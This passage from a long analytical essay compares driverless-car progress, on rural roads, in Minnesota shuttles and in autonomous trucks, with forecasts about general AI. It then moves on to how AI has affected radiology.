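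The shuttle did encounter some rare events. It steered and braked slightly for a cloud of dust behind a tractor, but did not react to a turkey running across the gravel. On one night drive, its positioning signal degraded and it drifted over the edge line onto the rumble strips before the driver took over. On a winter day, ice blinded the lidar within 20 minutes of the vehicle passing a safety check. The software could not detect the problem, and the vehicle "started to do some very strange things," Ahmad said. He concluded in 2025 that such vehicles were "not ready for prime time" without a trained safety driver.

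His conclusion applies mainly to the system he tested. That version of Apollo could not reverse or leave its lane to get around a parked car, and a robotaxi in San Francisco routinely needs to do both. Waymo's stated operating domain in California already includes rural roads. The Iowa team also drove the same loop repeatedly, adjusting the map and settings as it went, so the 99 percent result on that stretch of gravel is weak evidence of how the shuttle would perform on a gravel road it had never seen.

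### The cost of an idle car

Waymo gives a commercial reason for staying out of rural areas. It told Motor1, in *Waymo Won't Go Where Americans Need It Most. But Why?*, that it has "no plans for rural operation at this time" and is focusing on places with existing demand for ride-hailing, such as major metropolitan areas. A company is unlikely to admit that its cars couldn't handle rural roads, so this statement proves little by itself, but Waymo's history supports the commercial explanation.

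In the Full Stack Economics article on Waymo's slow start, Timothy B. Lee compared a map of where Waymo was testing in San Francisco in 2022 with a map of where people there took the most Uber and Lyft trips. Waymo's area left out downtown, the busiest part. Lee inferred that downtown was still too hard for the software but that Waymo would have to go there eventually, because the easy suburbs had too few customers. Waymo did move into dense cities, as he expected, and California now provides perhaps 70 percent of its rides. The company chose places with more demand over places that were easier to drive in, and most of the countryside has less demand than any suburb.

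Human drivers are a useful comparison because they can drive on gravel and on roads without lane markings. The Motor1 article describes an Uber ride its writer booked days in advance in 2024, in a rural county on the Michigan-Ohio border where the writer lives. The driver canceled less than an hour before pickup. If people who can already drive every road in the county seldom find it worthwhile to offer rides there, the absence of robotaxis needs no technical explanation.

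An invented example shows how the cost of a ride depends on the number of customers. Suppose a driverless taxi costs a fixed $150 a day for the vehicle, insurance, cleaning and a share of the staff, plus 50 cents a mile. Each ride takes five miles with a passenger and five without, close to Waymo's recent split in California. To reach every customer within ten minutes at 30 mph, a car must wait within five road miles of all of them. On a square grid of roads, one car can therefore cover a square five miles on a side, or 25 square miles. A busy car gives 20 rides a day, about as many as Waymo's do. The last column adds a driver for 16 hours a day at $20 an hour.

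| Requests per square mile per day | Rides per car per day | Cost per ride, driverless | Cost per ride, with a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20 | $12.50 | $28.50 |
| 0.4 | 10 | $20 | $52 |
| 0.2 | 5 | $35 | $99 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | $65 | $193 |
| 0.04 | 1 | $155 | $475 |

Once there are enough requests to keep a car busy, the number of requests hardly affects the cost. Below that point, the cost nearly doubles each time requests halve. This assumes perfect driving, so the increase comes entirely from cars standing idle.

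Uber's absence from an area does not rule out driverless taxis, which could eventually serve some places where human drivers cannot make a living. In the table, removing the driver saves $16 a ride in the city but $64 where a car gets five rides a day. If the fixed cost fell to $50 a day, a ride in the five-ride district would cost $15.

Unreliable cars would raise the cost further, because a crew has to drive out to each stranded car, and in the country the crew may be an hour away. If a recovery costs $200, needing one every 100 rides adds $2 to the cost of each ride, and needing one every ten rides adds $20. So a market with few riders also requires a more reliable car, but unless the cars fail very often, the time they sit idle costs more than the recoveries.

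### Free rides in Grand Rapids, Minnesota

Grand Rapids, a town of about 11,000 in northern Minnesota, has had automated shuttles since the fall of 2022. Public money and local grants paid for the service, called goMARTI, and the rides are free. According to Motor1, the service now has eight vehicles and more than 150 stops, covers about 20 square miles, and has completed over 40,000 trips. The vehicles drive themselves about 90 percent of the time. A licensed driver is always aboard, as Minnesota law requires.

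*goMARTI* (2025), the Minnesota Department of Transportation's evaluation, covers the service's first 27 months, in which it carried 18,698 riders. Only 891 different people had booked and completed a ride, and most of them rode at least weekly. This is consistent with a service that a small group of people without other transport rely on heavily. It carried 1.3 riders per service hour. If each hour needed one operator at $25, wages alone came to about $19 a rider. In 2024 the vehicles drove 102,046 miles for 11,566 riders, or nearly nine miles per rider.

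Daily Yonder (2022) put the cost of deploying the project at $3.5 million, or about $190 per rider over the 27 months. The money also paid for planning and outreach, so an established service should cost less, but no plausible fare would cover its cost. MnDOT lists finding sustainable funding as a task for the next phase, which has about $12 million for three years.

The winter results are more encouraging. The table shows the share of driving that was automated in the months with the most snow.

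| Month | Snow days, 2023 | Automated, 2023 | Snow days, 2024 | Automated, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 30.5% | 9 | 90.3% |
| February | 9 | 71.7% | 6 | 92.6% |
| March | 15 | 69.5% | 11 | 92.6% |
| December | 14 | 88.9% | 9 | 87.4% |

The first winter brought a near-record 110 inches of snow, so part of the improvement was luck. But December 2023 had almost as many snow days as the previous January, and the automated share was nearly three times as high. MnDOT credits several changes. The software got better at steering around snowbanks and braked hard less often for them and for falling snow. The routing favored main roads, which the city plows first, and the vehicles slowed down on back roads. Operators also learned not to take over when they didn't need to. The percentages do not separate the effects of better driving, an easier route and different human habits.

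Throughout 2024 the automated share stayed between 87 and 93 percent, and it was no higher in July than in January. This looks like a stall, and the weather can't be the main cause. Some of the remaining manual driving was planned, since operators still made unprotected left turns (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) by hand. As long as a fixed list of maneuvers stays manual, the share will level off however well the software handles surprises, so the plateau is weak evidence about the long tail.

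Below 0°F the lidar was outside its operating range, so the operator drove. At −22°F the cameras reached their limit too, and the service shut down for the day. Better hardware could remove both limits. One rural stretch of road had too few fixed objects for the vehicles to work out their position, so students installed some as part of a project. MnDOT also calls mobile coverage "essential" and wants a way for other towns to measure theirs.

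Grand Rapids is a favorable rural setting for automated shuttles. The shuttles began with a top speed of 35 mph on local roads, according to Carney and colleagues, so they did not have to turn into 55 mph traffic as the Iowa shuttle did. Besides watching the road, the operators helped passengers aboard and secured wheelchairs, which MnDOT says no automated vehicle platform can yet do alone. Even if the driving were solved, a service for people who cannot drive would need to replace that help before it could run without an operator.

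### Trucks on rural highways

Long-haul trucks cross the same countryside, but they have plenty of work on a small number of roads. Autonomous trucks already operate there, which suggests that rural land itself does not prevent automation. Paxton (2026) reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and that the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 vehicles equipped with Aurora's system.

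Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). That is $400,000 per truck, so at the company's target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive nearly 200,000 miles a year, or about 550 miles a day. Unlike a taxi that gets five rides a day, a driverless truck can drive that far because freight moves day and night between the same few cities and the truck doesn't have to stop for a driver's rest.

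This concentration also spreads the cost of mapping over more trips. If Aurora's 200 trucks shared 1,000 miles of mapped highway, they would pass each mile about 40,000 times a year. The goMARTI shuttles passed each lane mile of their network about 4,400 times in 2024. A robotaxi that made one trip a week to a farmhouse at the end of its own gravel road would pass each mile of that road about 100 times a year.

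Interstates are also the easiest rural roads in several ways. They have clear markings and no oncoming traffic in the same roadway, and vehicles can join them without turning across fast traffic, the most common reason for takeovers in Iowa. Rare cases still occur on them. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in two states in 2026, and a loaded truck that made the same mistake would be far more dangerous to a road crew. Aurora has not disclosed how often its trucks need help, so outsiders can't compare its record with Waymo's.

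Driverless trucks also arrived late. Paxton describes an industry that seemed close to success for years, and in which many startups and research projects failed in the early 2020s. Aurora planned to launch by the end of 2024 but started driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. At first the trucks ran only by day and in good weather, but the company added night driving that summer and rain later. This expansion suggests that driverless trucking was delayed rather than permanently confined to narrow conditions, although so far it has expanded more in hours and weather than in types of road.

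There is still little safety evidence. Waymo's fleet drives 440,000 miles in less than a day. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. If Aurora's 200 trucks drive as far as its revenue plan implies, they will cover that distance in about five weeks. Showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death, which the trucks would need nearly seven years to drive.

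Aurora's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2 million, so it would have to grow tenfold by the end of the year to reach the planned revenue rate. The company lost $270 million in the same quarter, according to 中财网. Truck supply may not be the obstacle, because the manufacturer Roush aims to build Aurora-equipped trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

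Kodiak, a smaller rival, first used its driverless trucks to haul sand on private, unpaved roads in the oil fields of West Texas. The roads are remote, but a single customer needs the same load moved over the same few miles all day. That demand was enough to bring driverless vehicles to dirt roads before they reached most American cities. But because the roads were private and the route was fixed, the trucks met far fewer strangers than a taxi on a county road would. By October 2026, Kodiak's founder was talking about putting highway uses first, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

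### How much the blank map proves

The absence of rural robotaxis is weak evidence that the cars can't handle the long tail of rural driving, because we would expect it either way. Suppose a company would certainly stay away if its cars couldn't handle rural roads, and would still stay away nine times out of ten if they could, because of the cost. Learning that no company operates there then raises the odds that the cars can't cope by only about 11 percent, which moves a probability of 50 percent to about 53 percent.

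The pilots in Iowa and Minnesota are better evidence than the absence of driverless service in rural areas. The systems tested were not ready to run without a person, mostly because of ordinary problems such as fast cross traffic and sensors that fail in the cold. The pilots don't show how Waymo's much stronger system would do on the same roads, because Waymo hasn't tried to run a service there.

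Rural places with many customers, such as a ski resort in January or a national park in July, would be the most informative test. The National Park Service tried automated shuttles at Yellowstone in 2021, but Carney and colleagues list their top speed as 15 mph, with a trained operator aboard. If robotaxi companies still avoid such places once their cars are cheap and plentiful, a lack of customers can no longer be the explanation, and the long tail or the weather becomes more likely.

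## Forecasts of driverless cars and what people concluded from them

People have long treated the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence about AI in general. They usually argue that if cars were late, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will be late too. How late the cars were depends on whose forecast we use. The best documented forecast comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who bet on driverless car progress and lost.

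### Christiano's two forecasts

Early in 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the probability at 60 percent, and by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50 percent. When the bets came due, only Phoenix came close to qualifying.

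Christiano remembers seeing wild optimism mainly in headlines, company valuations and Elon Musk's statements. Most of the people he consulted in technology and academia thought 50 percent was too high, and it seemed crazy to three who worked on self-driving cars. Looking back, he thought that with more experience he would have said 30 to 40 percent in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

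A single lost bet can't show whether he is right about that. Suppose someone in 2016 had given equal weight to Christiano's 60 percent and a skeptic's 10 percent. Christiano had given the actual outcome a 40 percent chance and the skeptic 90 percent, so the weight on the skeptic should rise from 50 to about 69 percent. That is a real but modest shift, and Christiano also described his own update as fairly small.

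In the discussion of his lost bets, he gave a second forecast, with a median of about 2.5 years, or around the end of January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He also said he would still bet at even odds on July 2028. He had changed his median from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the number was.

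Waymo served five areas in November 2025. Miami became the sixth in late January 2026, when the company began inviting people from a 10,000-person waiting list (CBS News, *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida*). On February 24 it opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing the total to ten metropolitan areas (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, so the tenth city on Christiano's list was Nashville, which opened on April 7 (Panzer, *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*, 2026). If San Jose counts separately from San Francisco, the tenth came in February. Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* counted 11 cities in May, consistent with these openings.

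At first, however, only invited riders could use the newer services. Miami opened to everyone in mid-April, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026), and Nashville, Dallas and Houston followed over the summer. Waymo announced that San Antonio and San Diego opened fully on October 14. That took the total past ten cities on the strictest reading, including Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo works through Uber.

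| What counts as a city with service | Tenth city | Compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Any metropolitan area, invited riders | February 24, 2026 | under a month late |
| One of the 50 largest cities, invited riders | April 7, 2026 | over two months late |
| One of the 50 largest cities, open to anyone | October 14, 2026 | over eight months late |

The second forecast was good. A median forecast should be too early about half the time, and all three dates fall well before July 2028. The original bet came true roughly three years late.

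Luck still played a large part, because nearly all of this progress came from one company, Waymo. When Christiano made his second forecast, Cruise was carrying members of the public in several cities and had announced plans for more, but it stopped operating a few months later. In February 2026, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were still testing in only a few US cities (Associated Press, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). If Waymo had given up too, the forecast would probably have missed by years.

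Some of the 2016 bets had a higher threshold, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes after allowing for bad weather. Christiano's median for that was 3.5 years, or about the end of January 2027. The threshold looks certain to be met later than that. If homes and jobs were spread independently, a service area would have to contain about 71 percent of each to cover half of all commutes (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Waymo's Houston service area was about 50 square miles in September 2026, while the city is about 640 square miles.

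Industry forecasts are still too optimistic about timing. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of the year. That November it was giving a little over half a million.

*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, by Jeff Atwood (writing as codinghorror), announced another public bet, which is still open. Atwood wagered $10,000 for charity with the programmer John Carmack, who bet that level 5 cars would be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. Level 5 allows no restricted operating domain, so Waymo's service would not qualify however many cities it reached, and Carmack could lose even if most Americans could hail a driverless taxi.

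### Driving as a lower bound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most direct argument from cars to general AI in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 post. He argued that an AGI should be able to drive, since people can, and that a self-driving car needs only some of an AGI's abilities, so AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves as well as people do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was predicting that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away, and probably much further, because he considered driving a very low bound on what an AGI must be able to do.

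After Musk said that a million Teslas with self-driving hardware would be on the road in 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that none would be working as driverless taxis at the end of that year.

His use of Urmson's figure is shakier. A reader quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a 30-to-50-year phase-in. On that reading, the range is the time needed to replace the country's cars, which can take decades after the technology works. Brooks answered that Urmson meant level 5 and that the early services would run only in limited areas, and he was right about the areas. The reader took Urmson to be promising tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years, but Waymo had about 3,800 after seven years.

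Even if Urmson was talking about level 5, the conclusion applies only to an AI that can do everything a person can, not to software that can do the work of an accountant or a mathematician but can't drive. Brooks also used the argument to dismiss the idea that AGI could threaten humanity any time soon. That doesn't follow, because an AI could put office workers out of a job or help design a weapon without being able to drive.

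### Why demonstrations mislead

*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Karpathy at length on self-driving demonstrations. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy took a Waymo ride through Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the product was close. He now expects a long gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences, because each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work.

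The record of self-driving cars since then has mostly supported his view. About 12 years after that perfect ride, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets but kept entering closed freeway lanes. However, he may have underestimated how much had already changed. In October 2025 he called the existing services "pretty minimal" and said of the human driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." But Waymo's few remote assistants do very little of the driving, and its fleet almost doubled in the year to September 2026.

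In 2023, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued that forecasters miss the remaining work because people discover how hard some problems are only as they solve parts of them. Nobody learns how a car copes with windblown trash until the car can stay in its lane, and it can't drive enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can cope with trash. Each success uncovers more tasks, so estimates of the remaining work can grow even while progress is fast. His examples included people disabling robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a Cruise car that drove into wet concrete.

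The power-law model from the arithmetic of rare events also predicts that common problems appear before rare ones, but Newman adds that later problems depend on earlier ones. Waymo's later troubles fit this well. Its cars could not drive into closed freeway lanes with passengers aboard until the company offered freeway rides, and a power cut could not overwhelm its remote staff until it had a large fleet.

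Newman expected the same in AI and leaned toward AGI being decades away. In 2023, he wrote that AI was succeeding at one kind of task, the kind a new hire could do in the first five minutes on the job, without background knowledge of the company or a long process of trial and revision. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Newman had warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly without reaching full AGI, but it passed the limit he identified in about three years.

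His argument also shows only the direction of the error. If forecasters know that hidden work always makes their dates too early, they can move the dates back and then have no further reason to expect delay. Christiano's second forecast, made after he lost the first, came close.

### What Tesla's failure shows

*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, a late-2025 essay by Yarrow Bouchard, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, but seven years later it ran about 2,000 vehicles. Cruise, Uber, Argo and others had given up. Tesla had far more cars collecting data than anyone else, and Bouchard had once expected that data to produce a car that could drive anywhere. It had not, so Bouchard doubted that scale would work for Waymo either. Bouchard sees no plausible reason for self-driving to remain unsolved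 if AGI is imminent, and predicts that AI will not substitute for people in complex jobs within the next five to ten years.

A year later, Bouchard's title still holds, since no car can drive everywhere, but the pessimism about Waymo looks less sound. Bouchard suspected that engineers had to give special attention to every street in each new city, which might always keep expansion slow. Waymo's expansion has since sped up, but partly because of money and permits, so engineers may still be doing that work.

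A reader who had written on robotaxi regulation with Bryant Walker Smith argued that a robotaxi service would be a success if many people preferred it to other transport, it was safer and cleaner than what it replaced, and it paid for itself, even if it always needed remote staff and a restricted domain. Christiano's bets used a similar standard but Carmack's doesn't, which is largely why one side can call driving nearly solved while the other calls it nowhere close.

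Bouchard's leading example of hype from AI companies is now a weak one. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by the end of that year, and it didn't come close. By October 2026, however, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the code changes. The forecast was too early but right about the direction of change, and engineers now spend much of their time supervising.

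### Is driving a special case?

Christiano thinks people learn too much from the single example of driverless cars, because driving depends more on vigilance than most jobs do. Most minutes of driving are easy, and a driver's main job is not to fail in the few that are hard. Drivers make a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, while software engineers can think about their code, test it and correct it before anyone relies on it.

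A system that can reliably recognize a correct answer needs only one successful attempt. If it solves a hard problem on just 1 percent of its attempts, it has a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A car has to get through every hard moment. To have the same chance of getting through 500 in a row, it can fail on only about one in 76,000.

Karpathy would accept this for casual programming but not for software that the public depends on. One mistake in such software can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, so he expects the same long march of nines as in driving. The disagreement is about whether checks catch the errors that matter. Tests catch mistakes that somebody thought to test for, but security holes are often mistakes that nobody imagined, much as a driving simulator lacks scenes that nobody built.

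In the discussion of Christiano's lost bets, a developer of self-driving software compared the feedback available in chip design and trial law. A chip designer can measure within hours whether part of a design works, while a trial lawyer may argue one case in six months. The verdict also depends on the judge, the jury and the news that week, so an AI could learn little from it. Another participant replied that an AI could study past cases and practice in front of simulated juries. The practice would help only if the simulated juries behaved like real ones, and checking that would again depend on slow feedback from real trials.

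Christiano also replies that nobody knows whether driving is easier than science for a machine. People are good at seeing and reacting because evolution shaped them for it, and they find calculation hard because they started doing it only recently. The reverse may be true for machines, an idea known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If so, AI could be late at driving and early at mathematics, and the delays in driverless cars would be weak evidence about when AI will become good at mathematics or science.

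Several people have instead blamed hardware, because a car's computer has to fit in the car and run on its battery. One participant in the same discussion estimated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or about 0.65 percent of a Model 3's battery over ten hours of driving. A system ten times as large would use about 6.5 percent, and one a hundred times as large about 65 percent. Office software runs in data centers and doesn't have these limits. Engineers could test this explanation by giving a large data-center model recordings of scenes the cars handled badly, such as the police traffic break on Interstate 280. If the model usually interpreted them correctly, the limited size of the onboard computer would be part of the problem.

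Another explanation for Tesla's troubles is poor sensors. Older Teslas had low-resolution cameras, so their software had a harder task than a human driver does, while Waymo's lidar made the task easier. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about AI from Tesla's troubles. That may be right about Tesla, but it doesn't explain Waymo's remaining failures, such as the one in the San Antonio flood, where the sensors had worked.

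Others blamed the practice of building driving software from many hand-designed parts, and expected human-level driving once companies trained single large networks instead. That may still happen, but if Koopman is right that faults in such networks are harder to correct, the change could cause new delays.

### Mathematics before driving

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that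 a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Very few people can do work of this kind, while most adults can drive. So the claim that driving is easier for AI and will come first is wrong, at least if "driving" means driving anywhere. Brooks's argument holds only by definition, since an AI that can't drive in a snowstorm still lacks a human ability. Bouchard's version is weaker because it assumes that an AI close to general human ability would already have solved driving, but AI has passed nearly all humans at a much rarer skill while driving remains unsolved.

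Comparing driverless cars with AI that proves theorems is somewhat unfair to the cars. AI gets credit for each theorem it proves, and nobody counts its failed attempts or the famous problems, such as P versus NP, that are still open. Driverless cars get little credit for millions of ordinary rides and a great deal of attention for each failure. Driving came first if the test is doing the job somewhere, since driverless cars were giving rides in Phoenix in 2020, but neither technology can yet do everything in its field.

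Mathematics is also the field most favorable to Christiano's reply, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The proofs show that AI can do very hard intellectual work when checking is nearly perfect, but not how well it will do where errors stay hidden for months, as with a missed tumor.

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, an earlier wager from skeptics who doubted that AGI was near, listed both physical and intellectual milestones. They included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 80 percent on a set of competition programming problems, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in 2025. One of the skeptics later conceded having misjudged other items on the list but still suspected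 that they had been right about the dishes. The programming benchmark proved flawed because incorrect programs could pass its tests, so a high score would have shown less than the bet assumed.

### Two track records

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low, whereas forecasts of driverless cars were too optimistic. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still predicted too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most but still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

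| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016: ride services in ten US cities | 60% likely by July 2023 | February to October 2026 |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | within five years | about 3,800 Waymos after seven |
| Christiano, 2023: ten of the 50 largest cities | median early 2026 | February to October 2026 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
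| Todd: best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The car forecasts were about services that had to work with nobody in the driver's seat. Those services depended on safety evidence, permits and vehicles as well as software. An AI benchmark score is an average over problems already written down, so it is closer to a demonstration ride than to a driverless service. Revenue is a harder test, because customers have to find the product worth paying for. But people will pay for an assistant that makes mistakes as long as they can correct them, just as drivers pay for Tesla's driver assistance.

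Both records could be right if forecasters underestimate how quickly AI's abilities grow and overestimate how soon people can leave it unsupervised. Moravec's paradox could also explain the pattern, if physical work is simply harder for machines. Evidence from purely cognitive work that needs high reliability would help decide between these explanations.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 on when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The dates would be later without that assumption.

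This question leaves out driving, so Brooks's lower bound doesn't apply to it, but the word "every" still gives it a long tail. If AI outperformed strong professionals in 99 percent of 500 occupations, it would still have five to go before reaching the milestone, although most office workers would have felt the effects years earlier. This is one reason to read 2047 and 2050 as dates for the last few occupations. Superforecasters as a group, along with the public, also had the worst record in Todd's scoring, so their dates may again be too late.

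In 2023 Christiano gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of arbitrary human experts. He noted that the people working on self-driving cars had thought his odds for the cars were too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent was too low. The people working on cars were right, which is some reason to take the AI researchers seriously, though researchers may also be drawn to AI because they expect it to succeed.

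### Predictions for cognitive work

These arguments disagree about work that involves no driving at all, and each would lose support from a different result.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: checking makes most jobs easier to automate than driving | AI works alone sooner where people or software can catch errors before they do harm | Checkable work still needs a person on every task years after AI does it well |
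| Karpathy: costly errors mean a long march of nines | Years pass between a good demonstration and unsupervised use in medicine or critical software | Unsupervised use follows within months, and serious failures stay rare |
| Newman: each solved part exposes more work | Estimates of the remaining work grow as AI improves | Estimates shrink steadily, and new obstacles turn out to be minor |
| Bouchard: deep learning can't handle real-world complexity | AI does not replace people in complex jobs by 2030 to 2035 | Employers hand over whole jobs, with no hidden staff doing the hard parts |

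One participant in the discussion of Christiano's bets also concluded from driverless cars that AI would be an increasingly capable assistant long before it could replace a worker outright. Anyone testing this prediction by counting jobs would have to include hidden staff who handle the difficult cases, as remote assistants do for robotaxis.

Of the cognitive cases, reading medical scans is the most like driving, because a missed tumor can do serious harm and may stay hidden for months. Programmers can test much of their work within minutes, although a security hole can go unnoticed for years. In customer service a mistake usually does little harm, but customers can ask for anything. If the harm from errors holds automation back, radiologists should keep control of their work longest. If the variety of requests matters more, customer service should be hard to automate fully even though its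 errors are usually minor.

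## Medical diagnosis and radiology

Medical diagnosis is probably the cognitive work closest to driving. Its errors are serious and can go unnoticed, a licensed person has to answer for each mistake, and most clinics eventually see a patient with a rare disease. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

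### Ten years after the advice

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent in the ten years after Geoffrey Hinton's prediction. Their average pay rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000, and case loads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals also lack imaging technologists to run the scanners, and the San Francisco Bay Area alone is short of 600, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

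The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak in 2016, distinguishes his forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people. The advice was clearly bad, because radiology residencies last five or six years and a graduate who ignored it and started in 2016 would have qualified during a shortage. Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, but he still thinks he was right about the general direction.

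Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. When software speeds up that task, radiologists spend more time advising other doctors, monitoring patients and performing procedures. Faster, cheaper imaging also leads doctors to order more scans. Job numbers are therefore a poor measure of how well AI reads a scan.

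### One product, one finding

Most image-reading AI has followed a pattern that Chinese developers call "one disease, one model", as 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) explains. A developer trains a program to find, say, lung nodules, and hospitals use it only for that. The body part, type of scan and disease act as the program's operational design domain, much as roads and weather do for a self-driving car. A lung-nodule program can be excellent inside its domain and still fail to flag a broken rib on the same scan.

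Diagnostic AI expands slowly when each disease needs its own model. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, needs two to three years per disease to collect cases, label them, train a model and validate it. Zhang Jianpeng, who worked on its bowel cancer model, wondered whether a lifetime would be long enough to finish at that pace, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). At two years each, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 conditions.

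Adding products also adds false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 30 of these products, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of the scans without the finding it looks for. If the errors are independent, 79 percent of normal scans will have at least one false flag, and a radiologist has to rule out each one. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, gives this as a reason detection tools can slow radiologists down.

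In September 2026, DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published a general model, RADAR, in *Science*. It checks contrast-enhanced CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal structures. According to the abstract, the developers trained it on more than 400,000 examinations paired with the reports radiologists had already written, so nobody had to label the images by hand. They had the model match each organ with the sentences about it, copying the way doctors work through an abdomen.

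RADAR and 26 radiologists then read scans from the same 300 patients. On average, RADAR did better than 23 of the radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior. With RADAR's prompts, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of disease they caught) rose by about 10 percent, and they read each case 30.7 percent faster. For abdominal CT, these results seem to support Hinton's ten-year limit for image reading much more than his advice to stop training radiologists.

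With that time saving, the number of scans would have to rise 44 percent for reading them to take as many hours as before. Case loads rose 25 percent in about seven years. If every kind of scan became this much quicker to read, rising demand might no longer protect radiologists' jobs.

RADAR is still far from reading scans alone. Its average AUC was 0.913, which means it scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 91 percent of the time. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, a threshold that catches 90 percent of cases would also flag about a quarter of the patients who don't have the condition.

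### Moving to another hospital

Programs that detect a single finding have often done worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). In three of five comparisons, networks trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays did significantly worse at an outside hospital. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the others, so recognizing the hospital system helped predict pneumonia in training but not elsewhere.

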